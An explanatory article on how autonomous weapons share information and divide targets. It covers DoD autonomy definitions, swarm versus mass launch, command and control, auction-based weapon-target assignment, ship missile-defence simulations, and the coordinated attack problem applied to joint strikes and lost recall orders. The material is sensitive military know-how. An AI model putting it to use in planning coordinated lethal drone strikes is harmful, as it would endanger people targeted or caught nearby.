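# How autonomous weapons share information before an attack, and how command is organised among robots and people

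## What are coordinated weapons and a chain of command among robots?

Coordinated weapons exchange information or watch one another, and adjust their actions to the group. For example, one drone finds a vehicle and sends its position to a second drone, which attacks while a third holds back. Lin, Bekey and Abney (2008) discuss such weapons in one paragraph, headed "Coordinated attacks", of *Autonomous Military Robotics*, a report for the US Office of Naval Research. They write that more data is generally better than less for a decision as serious as a military strike, and that robots operating as a team may need a chain of command among themselves as well as a way to coordinate their actions. They also warn that more complex systems have more openings for error, which in a military robot may be fatal.

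Lin and colleagues included these claims in a long list of open problems and offered no evidence for them. Engineers have since run simulations and trials, and armies have used coordinated drones in war, so the sections below can test each claim. The promise of better data conflicts with the warning about complexity, because the radio links and shared records that carry the data add that complexity. The remark about a chain of command is harder to test, since it is not obvious what rank or obedience would mean between machines.

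Suppose that one operator, the person who directs or supervises the machines during a mission, has five machines. A and B carry cameras and search. C, D and E carry explosives and can strike. They depend on radio links to the operator and to each other, and any of these links may fail. When A reports a vehicle, a person or a machine has to determine whether it is a lawful target, whether B is looking at the same vehicle or a second one, and which of C, D and E should strike.

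### Who selects the target?

Lin and colleagues defined a robot as a powered machine that senses, thinks and acts, and autonomy as the ability to operate for extended periods without external control, at least in some areas of operation. This definition of autonomy is too broad for classifying weapons, because a drone that steers itself but fires only on a person's command has some autonomy under it. A narrower definition, which spread from American policy into the wider debate, depends on whether the weapon chooses its own target.

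Under the U.S. Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* (2023), an autonomous weapon is one that, once activated, can select and attack targets without further action by an operator. A semi-autonomous weapon attacks only individual targets, or specific groups of targets, that an operator has selected. Such a weapon may still find, track and identify objects on its own, point them out to the operator, rank the targets the operator has chosen, time its shot and home in. An autonomous weapon may have a supervisor who can break off an attack, but it still counts as autonomous because it can attack without that person's approval.

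One particular formation of enemy tanks counts as a "specific group", but a model of tank does not, because the directive excludes general classes and types. If the operator of the five machines marks the vehicle that A has found, and C destroys it, C is acting as a semi-autonomous weapon. If the operator tells the group to destroy any missile launcher in a certain valley, and C picks one out, C is acting as an autonomous weapon, even though a person chose the kind of target.

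A weapon's category can become unclear during a single flight. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, an analysis from July 2026, describes a hypothetical case in which a brigade launches a swarm at a tank formation that aerial reconnaissance detected twenty minutes earlier. By the time the drones arrive, the tanks have scattered to find cover. It is uncertain whether the drones may then hunt for individual tanks presumed to have belonged to the formation, and whether those tanks would still be targets that a person had selected. The category depends on military policy as well as engineering. According to Just Security, the Altius drone, made by the American company Anduril, can carry out a whole mission by itself, but the company's chief executive said in a 2023 interview that an operator must still approve each attack. If its users dropped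 that rule, the drone would change category.

The definitions may also change. *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (Liang, 2026) reported that President Trump signed a memorandum on June 5, 2026 giving the Pentagon 90 days to rewrite the directive. Two months earlier, the Pentagon had revised its targeting doctrine and now foresees systems in which AI initiates actions while people monitor them, according to NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*. A Pentagon official replied that a human is always in the loop for critical decisions and that the department's AI does not select or strike targets on its own.

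How far machines coordinate is a separate question from how far they choose their own targets, though public argument about "killer swarms" tends to confuse the two. The Israeli Harpy drone, which dates from the early 1990s, detects and destroys radar emitters, and Just Security considers it arguably autonomous although it needs no group to do this. A closely coordinated group, by contrast, can be semi-autonomous. *Swarm Robotics* (Ekelhof and Persi Paoli, 2020), a study for the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR), describes an arrangement in which a person decides which target to attack and authorises the swarm as a whole. The machines then work out which of them should carry out the attack, based on factors such as distance and payload.

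### Many drones launched together, and drones that coordinate

Experts don't agree on a definition of a swarm, so Ekelhof and Persi Paoli proposed a working one, which is a system of several robots that coordinate their actions towards a goal. Some experts count two machines as a swarm, while others require at least forty. The machines can differ, so a group with separate searchers and strikers qualifies, although mixed swarms are reportedly harder to build than uniform ones.

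Even a very large group of drones may not meet the definition of a swarm. Intel flew 1,218 drones in a light show for the 2018 Winter Olympics, a record at the time. An external computer commanded each drone, and the drones made no decisions. From the ground this looks like collective behaviour, and Ekelhof and Persi Paoli acknowledge that it can be hard to tell whether a group of drones is a swarm without knowing the algorithms.

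The same difficulty arises with reports from wars. When 13 roughly built drones attacked two Russian bases in Syria in January 2018, some Western media called it the first swarm attack. Air & Space Magazine's *When is a Drone Swarm Not a Swarm?* objected that the attack was coordinated but the drones were a loose formation rather than a swarm. Ukraine's Operation Spiderweb, which struck airfields deep inside Russia in June 2025, is more instructive because it worked so well. Scientific American's *How Drone Swarms Work* attributes its effect to satellite navigation, autonomy and a preprogrammed target for each drone, and uses it to show what drones can do without communicating with one another. Just Security's account says instead that operators selected the targets on their screens, but it also describes no exchange of information between the drones. The success of a mass attack is therefore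 not evidence that coordination helped.

The two cases differ in whether information that one machine gathers changes what another machine does. By the drone analyst Zachary Kallenborn's test, roughly, drones belong to one swarm if they serve the same objective and autonomously share information that affects their actions, even when they are miles apart. Suppose the operator launches C, D and E with separate coordinates for each. If an enemy shoots down C, the other two fly on, and C's target survives. In a coordinated group, D may detect the loss and take over C's target. Kallenborn calls this self-healing.

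Autonomous weapons can share information without radio. Ekelhof and Persi Paoli distinguish explicit communication, such as radio, infrared or laser signals, from implicit communication, in which each machine observes its neighbours, as fish do in a school. Machines can also follow a common plan, so that each can predict the others' moves. An enemy may jam, fake or break into explicit signals. Implicit methods are less exposed to such attacks, though a machine that only watches its neighbours presumably learns less than one that receives their data.

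In the well-known "boids" computer simulation, each artificial bird follows three rules: stay close to the others, avoid bumping into them, and fly at about their speed. A thousand such birds form something that resembles a flock, with no leader and no orders. The 2008 suggestion that a team of robots may need a chain of command therefore does not hold for flying in formation. It is much harder to say whether robots need one to decide on an attack, since a flock never has to agree on which bird will destroy something.

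One reason for having a leader is that it can reduce the number of communication links. If every machine in a group of *n* exchanges data directly with every other, the group has *n*(*n* − 1)/2 links, so five machines have ten links, ten machines have 45, and a hundred have 4,950. If one machine relays all the data instead, a group of five needs only four links, but losing that machine cuts all four. Birds avoid needing so many links because each attends only to those nearby. Kallenborn sees the capacity to manage these exchanges as the main limit on swarm size. This lends some support to the warning about complexity, though more links do not by themselves mean more mistaken attacks.

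### Command, control and the chain that joins them

Command and control are different things, though soldiers use the phrase almost as one word, and the difference determines what a robot in charge of other robots can be. Ekelhof and Persi Paoli take their definitions from the shared glossaries of NATO, the European Union and the United Nations. Command is the authority vested in an individual member of the armed forces to direct, coordinate and control military forces. Control is authority over part of the activities of subordinate organisations, together with responsibility for implementing orders. They sum up command as the "what" and control as the "how". The two form a loop in which a commander decides, others carry out the decision and monitor the result, and their reports inform the next decision.

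Command in this sense belongs to people. The definition in the U.S. Army's *Combined Arms Center launches new mission command doctrine* requires a "properly designated commander", and the Australian Defence Force's *ADF-P-0 Command* (2024) lists responsibility, authority and accountability as attributes of a commander. If machine A assigns C to one target and D to another, A is directing tasks, which is control. A has no legal authority over C and cannot answer to a superior for the outcome as an officer can. Ekelhof and Persi Paoli draw a similar distinction, suggesting that once a person has ordered a swarm's deployment, the swarm could be said to exercise tactical control over its own members.

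The chain of command is the line of authority along which orders pass down and reports pass up. Most major armies divide it into three levels. Strategic command translates a political aim into military objectives and limits the means that may be used. Operational command turns those objectives into concrete tasks. Tactical command directs the units that may meet the enemy. A swarm works at this level, even when the decision to deploy it came from much higher up.

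Armies have chains of command partly because no commander can see everything. US Army doctrine, as reproduced in The Lightning Press' *ADRP 6-0 Mission Command (2012)*, holds that no single person is ever informed enough to make every important decision in combat, or could keep up with the number of them. A chain divides that work, directs many units toward the same objective, and fixes who may order what, so that someone can later trace a decision to a person. The first two purposes carry over to machines fairly well. Machine A cannot see the whole valley any more than a lieutenant can, and C and D waste a weapon if both attack the same vehicle. Accountability does not carry over, because a machine cannot be held to account.

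A chain of command also affects what the people at the top know. Ekelhof and Persi Paoli give the example of a targeteer, a specialist who analyses and nominates targets. By putting forward one target and disregarding others, the targeteer narrows the commander's options. Machine A does something similar when it reports one vehicle and filters out another. The operator still makes the formal decision, but the quality of that decision depends on the report. More data from A and B will help only if their filters do not share a fault.

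Human chains of command tolerate gaps because orders usually come with a purpose. The commander's intent is a statement of what an operation should achieve, and subordinates may depart from the plan to achieve it. If a route is impassable, a lieutenant who knows why the hill matters can find another way up. India's armed forces describe their approach as centralised intent and decentralised execution, in which the commander states the "what" and leaves the "way" open.

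Passing intent to a machine is harder. In 2020 Ekelhof and Persi Paoli considered that nobody could reasonably expect robots to carry out the order "take that hill". A swarm could go to an area, look for red things and form a protective boundary around them, provided that a programmer had first defined "red thing" and "protective boundary". Advances in AI have since made software much better at interpreting plain orders, but they do not entirely remove the difficulty of translating intent into instructions. An order has to be precise enough to produce predictable behaviour and simple enough for an operator under pressure to give.

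"Chain of command among robots" is therefore a borrowed phrase for the way control is arranged under a person's command. Ekelhof and Persi Paoli describe four such arrangements, which range from a single central controller to a group without any leader. All four depend to some degree on communication, which many armies count as a third element alongside command and control because orders and reports can't get through without it. An enemy can jam radio, and under water it may not work at all. If the operator's link to the five machines fails just after A has reported the vehicle, the chain no longer includes a person. C, D and E must then wait, carry on with their last order, or follow another machine, depending on rules that people wrote before the launch.

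## What do weapons tell one another before an attack, and how do they divide the targets?

Before C, D or E can strike the vehicle that A has reported, the group must decide which of them will attack it. Drones, ships and missile batteries exchange similar messages to make this decision. *Network Models Within ACES* (McDonald, Gassler and Holub, 2002) describes the radio traffic in a missile-defence simulator from Johns Hopkins University. It separates information that builds a shared picture of the situation from information that coordinates the attacks.

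Each machine shares its own position and condition, along with tracks, which are the system's records of detected objects. If D reports where it is, how much fuel it has and whether its weapon works, the others can avoid colliding with it or mistaking it for an enemy, and can judge which vehicles it could still reach. A track needs a confidence value as well as a position, so that the receiver knows how much weight to give it. Suppose A places a vehicle 100 metres along a road with a typical error of 50 metres, and B places it at 130 metres with a typical error of 10 metres. The usual method weights each report by the inverse of its squared error, so B's report counts 25 times as much as A's and the combined estimate is about 129 metres. Combining the reports helps only if A and B have detected the same vehicle. *The Cooperative Engagement Capability* (1995) describes a US Navy system that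 combines radar measurements from many ships and weights each by its accuracy.

To coordinate an attack, a machine sends a claim, which announces that it is taking a target, or a bid, which estimates how well it could attack that target. Machines may also agree on a time, so that several weapons arrive together before the first explosion scatters the other vehicles, or so that one weapon stays away until another has left the area. After the attack, a report of the result shows whether the target needs another weapon. In the Johns Hopkins simulator, a ship whose interceptor failed sent the message "engagement terminated". Other ships had been treating the missile as taken, and the message freed them to fire at it.

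### Why machines should not choose alone

Suppose ten machines each pick one of ten targets at random, without sharing information. Each machine has a 0.9 probability of passing over a given target, so the probability that all ten pass over it is 0.9^10, or about 0.35. On average, about 3.5 targets are left unpicked, 3.9 are picked by one machine, and 2.6 are picked by two or more. Even with more machines, the share left unpicked stays near 37 percent if the number of targets grows equally. Real machines could do worse than random ones, because if all ten run the same software on the same data, they may all pick the same "best" target.

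Sometimes, though, it is best to attack the same target more than once. Suppose a commander has three weapons, each with a 50% chance of destroying whatever it attacks, and rates vehicle 1 at 10 points and vehicle 2 at 2 points. The first weapon sent at vehicle 1 removes 5 points on average, the second 2.5 and the third 1.25. The first weapon sent at vehicle 2 would remove only 1 point on average, so the best plan is to send all three at vehicle 1. In general, a target's expected surviving value is its starting value multiplied by (1 − *p*) for each weapon that attacks it, where *p* is that weapon's chance of destroying it.

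In *Distributed Marginal Return*, a paper supported by Australia's defence science agency, Mammadov, Pearce and colleagues (2026) look for the assignment of weapons to targets that minimises the total surviving value of the targets plus the cost of the weapons used. Operations researchers have worked on versions of this problem since 1958. It is NP-complete, which means no known method solves every large case exactly in a reasonable time, so practical systems use algorithms that find good but not necessarily optimal assignments. The quantity these algorithms minimise includes no term for harm to bystanders, although the paper's introduction credits them with minimising collateral damage. The method also takes the list of targets as given, so an assignment that is optimal by this measure can still send a weapon at a false target.

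### From fixed plans to auctions

The simplest scheme sets the order of targets before launch. C attacks the northernmost vehicle, D the next and E the one after that. The machines don't need to exchange messages as long as all three see the same vehicles. If a tree hides the northernmost vehicle from D, D counts from the wrong one, attacks E's target and leaves its own untouched. Dividing the ground into sectors is nearly as simple, since each machine attacks whatever targets appear in its own sector. Shafer, Phillippi and colleagues (2002), in *Distributed Weapons Coordination Conceptual Framework*, call such schemes static because they do not respond to events.

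Under first claim, each machine chooses its own target and announces it, and the others then leave that target alone. In the version for ships, which Shafer and colleagues call "shoot-and-shout", the announcement comes after the launch. The method requires very little data, but the quickest machine gets the target even if another had a better shot.

A central optimiser collects information from every machine and works out one plan for all of them. Vásárhelyi (2026), in *Drone Swarms*, argues for central control after decades of research on leaderless flocks and several years of running a drone-show company. A central planner can weigh the whole group's needs at once, and people can test it and trace its decisions more easily. The largest real swarms, some with several thousand drones, work this way. However, much of the evidence comes from light shows, where nobody is trying to jam the radio.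 A centrally controlled group also depends on one computer and the links to it.

In an auction, each machine estimates its own chances, because it has the best information about them. *The Contract Net Protocol* (Smith, 1980) describes a negotiation between computers that have tasks and computers that may be able to carry them out, and demonstrates it on a problem in distributed sensing. In the valley, A would announce the vehicles, and C, D and E would bid on them. A would then award each vehicle to the best bidder. *Consensus-Based Decentralized Auctions for Robust Task Allocation* (Choi, Brunet and How, 2009) removes the auctioneer. Each machine keeps its own record of the highest bid on each target and the bidder, compares this record with its neighbours' and gives up any target on which another machine has bid more.

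### A small auction by hand

Suppose there are three vehicles, and that each machine scores its own chances against each of them. A higher score means a better shot.

| Machine | Vehicle 1 | Vehicle 2 | Vehicle 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| C | 9 | 7 | 2 |
| D | 8 | 3 | 2 |
| E | 4 | 6 | 5 |

C and D both bid first on vehicle 1, and E bids on vehicle 2. When they compare records, C's 9 beats D's 8, so D withdraws. D's score of 3 for vehicle 2 can't beat E's 6, so D takes vehicle 3 for 2 points. Each machine now has one target, and the total is 17 points. A central optimiser would have sent C to vehicle 2, D to vehicle 1 and E to vehicle 3, for 20 points. The auction misses this plan because C keeps its highest-scoring target even though a different assignment would raise the group's total.

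Suppose E has an outdated position for vehicle 1 and scores itself 10 there instead of 4. E wins vehicle 1, C moves to vehicle 2, and D again ends up with vehicle 3. All three records match and no two machines share a target, so the auction has worked as designed. But the true total has dropped to 13, because E's real score is still 4. Choi and colleagues showed that their auctions still end without conflicts when machines hold different information, though this does not guarantee that the scores are accurate.

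It is worse if the weapons disagree about which vehicle is which. Suppose D has recorded vehicle 1 as a new vehicle, "vehicle 4". C bids 9 on vehicle 1, D bids 8 on vehicle 4 and E bids 6 on vehicle 2. No bids clash, so none of them withdraws. C and D attack the same vehicle, and vehicle 3 escapes. A broken radio link can have the same effect, because drones that are cut off from one another may each take on the same task based on outdated local information (*CC-OPI*, 2026).

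The consensus-based bundle algorithm, also from Choi and colleagues, extends the auction to machines that can do several tasks. A searcher such as B would bid on an ordered list of places to visit. *Decentralized Multi-Robot Task Allocation Under Degraded Communication* (Lott and Honary, 2026) tested a version in which a robot that loses one place on its list also drops all the later ones, because their value depended on the route. A drone that carries one explosive charge has only one task, so for it the bundle algorithm reduces to the simple auction above.

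The simple auction also limits each target to one weapon, which rules out the plan that sent all three at vehicle 1. Mammadov and colleagues remove this limit by having machines bid the extra value that one more weapon would add. They tested their method on randomly generated problems, some of them small enough for a computer to find the best answer by checking every possibility. On those, their method came very close to the best answer within one or two rounds of messages, while the simple auction took longer and ended further away. They acknowledge that the one-weapon limit put the simple auction at a disadvantage. Their method also requires each machine to wait until it has everyone's bids, which is awkward because they also assume that no machine knows how many others there are.

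### Four schemes against the same missile raid

The most useful side-by-side comparison comes from defence. Moskowitz, Gassler and Paulhamus (2002), in *A Comparison of Tactical Ballistic Missile Defense Engagement Coordination Schemes*, simulated four ships facing 20 ballistic missiles, all due to land within ten seconds. Each ship could normally deal with five missiles at a time, just enough to cover all 20, so if two ships attacked the same missile, another usually went unopposed. The task was harder because no missile was within reach of all four ships and four missiles were within reach of only one.

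The researchers ran each scheme 100 times with perfect radar and communications, and 100 times with realistic radar errors, limited bandwidth and interceptors that could fail.

| Scheme | What the ships exchange | Missiles nobody fired at (perfect conditions) | Missiles nobody fired at (realistic conditions) | Double attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Free fire | Nothing | Almost always 4 or 5 | About the same, sometimes 3 | At least 3 or 4 per run in perfect conditions |
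| Sectors | Nothing | Usually 6, sometimes 5 | Usually 5 or 6, sometimes 4 | None |
| First launch | A message after each launch | Fewer than with free fire or sectors | Slightly more than in perfect conditions | Few in perfect conditions, many more in realistic ones |
| Bids before launch | Every ship's possible shots | Close to none | Still the fewest, but only a little ahead of first launch | 3 in 100 runs in perfect conditions, many more in realistic ones |

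Assigning each ship a sector left more missiles unopposed than no coordination did. The planners had given each ship its own places to defend, but the raid was uneven. The first ship had four missiles to stop, the second seven, the third nine and the fourth none. The first ship coped, but the second usually missed two missiles and the third missed four. The fourth stood idle because the scheme did not let it help its neighbours. Sectors would presumably have worked much better if the raid had threatened every ship's places equally. They did prevent two ships from attacking the same missile, and they required no radio traffic.

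First launch let the idle ship join in, but it tended to pick the wrong ship to fire. It favoured the ship farthest from the interception point, which had to fire earliest because its interceptor had the longest flight. That ship could use up its capacity on missiles that other ships could have stopped, and then have nothing left for a missile that only it could reach.

In the bidding scheme, the ships compared their possible shots before any of them fired. Each ship ran the same tests in the same order on the same data, so they all reached the same plan without an auctioneer. The tests included whether a ship had time, capacity and interceptors to spare, how busy it was and how long its interceptor would take to arrive. If two ships were still tied, the one with the lower number fired.

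Bidding lost much of its benefit under realistic conditions because, as the "vehicle 4" example illustrates, the ships often gave one object several track numbers and so treated it as several threats. These duplicates caused 96 percent of the double attacks under first launch and 88 percent under bidding. The ships' shared records held an average of 28 track numbers for 25 objects, including five spent boosters that had separated from their warheads. Moskowitz and colleagues concluded that the poor quality of these records mattered more than slow messages. The ships stopped every missile in only one of the 400 realistic runs, and that run used bidding.

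These results support the 2008 claim that a team benefits from more data, at least when dividing targets, because both schemes that exchanged messages let fewer missiles go unopposed than the two that did not. However, the results come from a simulation of a single raid, and ballistic missiles are comparatively easy to recognise. Shafer and colleagues explain that a ballistic missile's predictable path reveals it as hostile, whereas a cruise missile or an aircraft is much harder to tell from friendly or neutral traffic. A vehicle in a valley is probably even harder to identify.

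### Coordination without radio

Machines can do some of this without sending messages, by watching one another. Moskowitz and colleagues suggest that when missiles are few and far apart, ships could track each other's interceptors and predict which missile each one was heading for. Similarly, C could see D turn towards vehicle 1 and go for vehicle 2. If the two vehicles are close together, however, D's heading fits both and C learns little. C and D may also turn at the same moment, see each other and both give way. A rule fixed in advance, such as that C always goes first, would prevent them from both giving way, but it wouldn't help C tell which vehicle D is heading for. Small drones also carry modest sensors, and *Flocking phase transition and threat responses in bio-inspired autonomous drone swarms* (2025) notes that the reliability and precision of those sensors tightly limit what such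 groups can do together.

In *Designing for Doctrine*, Enloe, a US Air Force captain and engineer, nevertheless argues that military swarms should depend far more on local rules like those of the boids simulation. Enloe disputes the idea that more information is always better, because a machine that relies on constant updates stops working properly when the updates stop. The essay argues from doctrine and design and reports no trial. Its rules cover navigation, spacing and collision avoidance, but don't determine whether C or D should attack a vehicle.

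Machines can also divide targets without exchanging messages if they start with the same facts and each make the same calculation. Lott and Honary tried this in a civilian simulation in which four robots had ten places to visit. In one test, every robot knew all the starting points and destinations, ran the same matching method and reached the same complete plan in all 100 trials. Losing half of all simulated radio messages made no difference, since the method did not need to send any. Once the robots were moving, they had to learn from each other which places they had already visited. When radio links were poor, robots using the same method made an average of 1.7 unnecessary visits per mission.

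### Bandwidth, delay and detection

Sending more messages does not ensure a better division of the work. Across all of Lott and Honary's tests with poor links, robots sent 5.2 messages for each step the team moved when using the simple auction and 2.1 when using the matching method. The auction's longest route was still slightly longer, at 26.0 steps against 24.8. *Event-Triggered Adaptive Consensus for Multi-Robot Task Allocation* (2026) describes the bundle algorithm's exchange of bids as a potential bottleneck in large groups or where bandwidth is scarce.

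Agreeing on who will fire also takes time. In the Johns Hopkins simulation, each ship could send an engagement message every 0.875 seconds, but one chance to transmit was not enough to guarantee that all four had reached the same decision. The researchers allowed 4.4 seconds for this under perfect conditions and 12.25 seconds under realistic ones. Once a planned launch was closer than that, the ships could no longer change who would fire. A vehicle at 36 kilometres an hour covers more than 120 metres in 12.25 seconds, so drones that took as long to agree would be acting on an old position unless they kept updating it.

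Mammadov and colleagues measure delay by the number of message rounds because they consider computing time usually negligible compared with radio time, but this is not true of every method. In Lott and Honary's simulation, a single message took about 0.04 seconds. In their test with ten destinations and perfect links, the median computing time for a complete allocation ranged from about 0.005 seconds for the matching method to 1.3 seconds for one that evolves whole team plans by trial and error.

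Every transmission can also give away the sender's position to an enemy who is listening. Mammadov and colleagues give this as a reason to keep the number of rounds low, but transmission time also depends on how much the machines send in each round. In their method, each machine may send a bid for every useful pairing of one of its weapons with a target, and it also passes on other machines' bids. In the largest case they simulated, with 15 machines, ten weapons on each and 30 targets, a round could involve up to 4,500 bids. A message that simply claims one target is far shorter, so a method using such messages might need more rounds but less transmission time.

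Leaderless groups can save some of this time by broadcasting without requiring confirmation, which Vásárhelyi describes as common practice. C can then broadcast that it is taking vehicle 1, but it cannot directly check whether D received the message.

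## Can machines agree to attack together when messages may be lost?

If C can destroy vehicle 1 by itself and D misses C's claim, the usual result is only a wasted weapon or an untouched target. A missed message matters much more if the vehicle has a defence that can stop one drone but not two arriving together. Each drone should then attack only if the other does. Computer scientists call this the coordinated attack problem. Jim Gray, a database researcher, posed it in 1978 as a story about two generals. Akkoyunlu, Ekanadham and Huber had published an earlier form in 1975, about two groups of gangsters.

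In *Knowledge and Common Knowledge in a Distributed Environment*, Halpern and Moses (1990) retell Gray's story of two army divisions camped on hills above an enemy-held valley. The divisions will win if they attack together, but either will lose if it attacks alone. Their generals have no plan in advance, and neither will attack without being sure that the other will too. They can communicate only through a messenger, who needs an hour to cross and may get lost or be captured. That night the messenger gets through every time, but the generals never attack.

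General A sends the message "attack at dawn", and B receives it. A doesn't know that B has it, so B sends back an acknowledgement. Now B doesn't know whether the acknowledgement arrived, and B knows that A won't attack without it. A must therefore acknowledge the acknowledgement, but then A has the same doubt about whether its message arrived.

### Taking away the last message

This exchange shows only that one procedure fails. The proof that every procedure fails starts by assuming that one works, meaning that neither general ever attacks alone. For example, suppose the generals attack after three messages have arrived: A's proposal, B's acknowledgement and A's confirmation.

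1. A sent the third message and attacks without knowing whether it arrived. A would therefore have attacked even if the messenger had got lost. Since the procedure never leaves one general to attack alone, B must attack in that case too. The third message makes no difference, and two are enough.
2. B sent the second message and attacks without knowing whether it arrived. By the same reasoning A must attack even if it did not, so one message is enough.
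3. A sent the first message and attacks without knowing whether it arrived, so B must attack after hearing nothing at all. But the generals had no plan, and a general who hears nothing stays in camp. The supposed procedure contradicts itself.

The argument works for any number of messages because each step removes one. Halpern and Moses conclude that any procedure that prevents one general from attacking alone also prevents the two from attacking together. They prove the same result even if the generals require only that, if one attacks, the other will eventually attack too.

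The proof doesn't depend on mistrust between the drones, and it would still apply if C and D ran identical software. Halpern (2018), in *A Computer Scientist Looks at Game Theory*, points out that distributed computing usually deals with processes running a protocol their designer gave them, while game theory deals with agents with their own interests. More intelligent drones would face the same limit, because it comes from what the received messages imply, however well a machine reasons about them.

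### What both sides would have to know

Halpern and Moses explain the failure using a precise definition of knowledge. A machine knows a fact if the fact holds in every situation that fits what the machine has observed. For a fact *φ*, *Eφ* means that everyone in the group knows *φ*, *E*²*φ* means that everyone knows that everyone knows *φ*, and so on. *φ* is common knowledge if *E*ᵏ*φ* holds for every *k*.

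These levels of knowledge can affect what someone is able to work out. In one puzzle, two children both have mud on their foreheads, and each can see the other's forehead but not their own. Their father announces that at least one of them is muddy, which both already knew, and then repeatedly asks whether either can prove that their own forehead is muddy. Both answer no the first time. Each then realises that the other would have answered yes on seeing a clean forehead, so both answer yes the second time. If the father had told each child privately, neither could have worked it out, because neither would have known that the other had been told.

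A joint attack needs every level of knowledge, while two muddy children need only the second. If C attacks under a procedure that never fails, C can infer that D is attacking, that D can infer the same about C, and so on without limit. Each message that arrives adds at most one level, so no finite exchange is enough. Halpern and Moses prove more generally that over an unreliable channel, nothing can become common knowledge unless it would have become so without any messages. Their exception is the time on a shared clock. At five o'clock, everyone who can see the clock has common knowledge that it is five o'clock, without sending anything.

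Unpredictable delay causes similar trouble even if no message is lost. Suppose every message from C to D arrives either at once or after exactly one second, and neither machine can tell which. C must wait a second after sending a message before it knows that D has it. D can't tell when C's second began, so it must wait a second after receiving the message before it knows that C knows this. Each further level of knowledge about what the other knows takes another second. If the machines share a clock and C writes the sending time into the message, the problem disappears, because both know that the message will have arrived by one second after that time.

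### What engineers can have instead

Computers coordinate all the time in spite of these results. Halpern and Moses explain that many tasks don't need perfect simultaneity. They add that, under suitable assumptions about how often messages get lost, a procedure can make it highly probable, though not certain, that if one general attacks, the other will too.

Drones can use synchronised clocks to time an attack. If C's and D's clocks never differ by more than a hundredth of a second, and both drones are due to strike at noon, they will strike within a hundredth of a second of each other, apart from errors in flying. If the operator sets that time before launch, the drones need no messages. This is consistent with the theorem because the plan was common knowledge from the start. But if C's weapon develops a fault two minutes before noon, C has to send D a message to call off the attack, and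 that message may be lost. The plan has made attack the default, meaning what a drone does if it receives no message. Exchanging "attack" and "hold" in the proof shows that no procedure can then cancel the attack while guaranteeing that one drone never turns back alone.

Sending several copies of a message reduces the risk that one machine attacks alone, but never to zero. If each copy has a 0.2 chance of being lost, independently of the others, the chance of losing all five copies is 0.2⁵, or about 0.03 percent. Ten copies are all lost about once in ten million attempts. Acknowledgements do not remove the risk either. Suppose C sends five copies and attacks regardless, while D attacks if it receives any of them. C then attacks alone about 0.03 percent of the time. If C instead waits for an acknowledgement, which D sends five times before attacking, C no longer attacks when D has received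 nothing. But D attacks alone if all five acknowledgements are lost, which happens about as often.

The arithmetic depends heavily on the assumption that copies are lost independently. A hill or a jammer that blocks one copy will probably block the next four as well. If there is a 1 percent chance that something blocks the channel for the whole exchange, the risk stays above 1 percent however many copies C sends.

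*A Tradeoff Between Safety and Liveness for Randomized Coordinated Attack Protocols* (Varghese and Lynch, 1992) assumes that an imagined enemy decides which messages get through, and protects the machines with a random number that the enemy cannot see. *An Epistemic Analysis of Random Coordinated Attack* (Lehnherr and Rajsbaum, 2026) explains the method. The machines exchange all their information in a fixed number of rounds, *R*. At the start, one of them draws a key, a whole number from 1 to *R*, each equally likely, and adds it to its messages. Each machine also keeps a level, which starts at 0. The level rises to 1 when the machine has heard, directly or through others, from every other machine, to 2 when it knows that all the others have reached 1, and so on. After the last round, a machine attacks if it knows the key, knows that every machine started out in favour of attacking, and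 has a level at least as high as the key.

To reach level 6, a machine must know that the others have reached 5, so final levels never differ by more than one. Suppose C and D have ten rounds, and all messages arrive in the first five. In round six, D's message reaches C but C's does not reach D, and after that the enemy blocks everything. C ends at level 6 and D at level 5. Both attack if the key is between 1 and 5, and neither does if it is between 7 and 10. C attacks alone only if the key is 6, which has a one in ten chance. No other pattern of losses gives the enemy a better chance than 1/*R*.

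Varghese and Lynch also proved that no procedure of this kind could reduce the risk below 1/(*R* + 1). Lehnherr and Rajsbaum raised that lower bound to 1/*R*, so no such procedure can improve on the one from 1992. The bound applies to procedures in which the machines always attack if all of them are in favour and every message arrives.

This procedure is slow to reduce the risk. Getting it down to 1 percent takes 100 rounds, or almost a minute and a half at the 0.875 seconds per round of the ships in the Johns Hopkins simulation. Matching the 0.03 percent that five copies gave would take more than 3,000 rounds, or about 45 minutes. Repetition looks so much better because its figure is based on random losses, while 1/*R* holds against the most damaging pattern an enemy could choose, provided the enemy can't read the key. The procedure also cancels some attacks that could have gone ahead. If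 only the last of ten rounds fails, C and D both end at level 9, and neither attacks if the key is 10.

If any machine opposes the attack before the first round, none will attack, no matter which messages the enemy blocks, because each machine treats the answer as no unless it has heard a "yes" from all the others. This makes the procedure useful for restraint, but it does not cover doubts that arise partway through.

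Larger groups often use a looser form of agreement, such as a majority view that spreads from neighbour to neighbour. Kelly (2025), in *Self-organised Communication-aware Control Structures for Robot Swarms*, a thesis funded by Britain's defence science laboratory, simulated 36 robots that had to decide whether black or white covered more of the floor. In half of the area, they could receive messages but not send them. Robots that mapped these dead zones and moved to places with better reception agreed more than 300 percent faster than robots that wandered at random, although this comparison counts only the runs that ended in the right answer. For a weapon, being right matters more than reaching agreement, and under one majority rule, with a single large dead zone, the mapping robots agreed on the wrong colour in 9 of 20 runs. Steering them away from one another's destinations reduced this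 to 5.

### Lost recall orders

The same mathematics applies to an order from a person. Suppose C and D are on their way to vehicle 1 when the operator sees children climbing out of it. One drone turning back is better than neither, so the operator can repeat the recall and let each drone obey as soon as it receives a copy, without waiting for the other. With five independent copies, each drone has about a 0.03 percent chance of missing them all. In a group of 100 drones, there is about a 3 percent chance that at least one flies on, and jamming could make this nearly certain.

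A drone that receives no messages cannot tell whether the operator has sent none or the link has failed. Someone has to decide before launch what it should do in that case. Engineers determine which options the drone has, but commanders should choose among them because the choice sets a limit on the use of force. This choice arises even for a single drone, where partitions and competing leaders are not an issue, and US policy restricts it for semi-autonomous weapons.

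The main military argument for attacking on silence is that, if silence means hold, an enemy who can jam the radio can stop every attack without shooting anything down. Other units may also depend on the strike, such as soldiers who start crossing the valley at noon because the launcher should be destroyed by then. The humanitarian argument covers fewer cases. If the launcher is about to fire on a town, people there will die if the drones hold. A drone that runs out of fuel while waiting with a live charge may also come down on a house, unless its designers gave it a safe way to disarm or a place to go.

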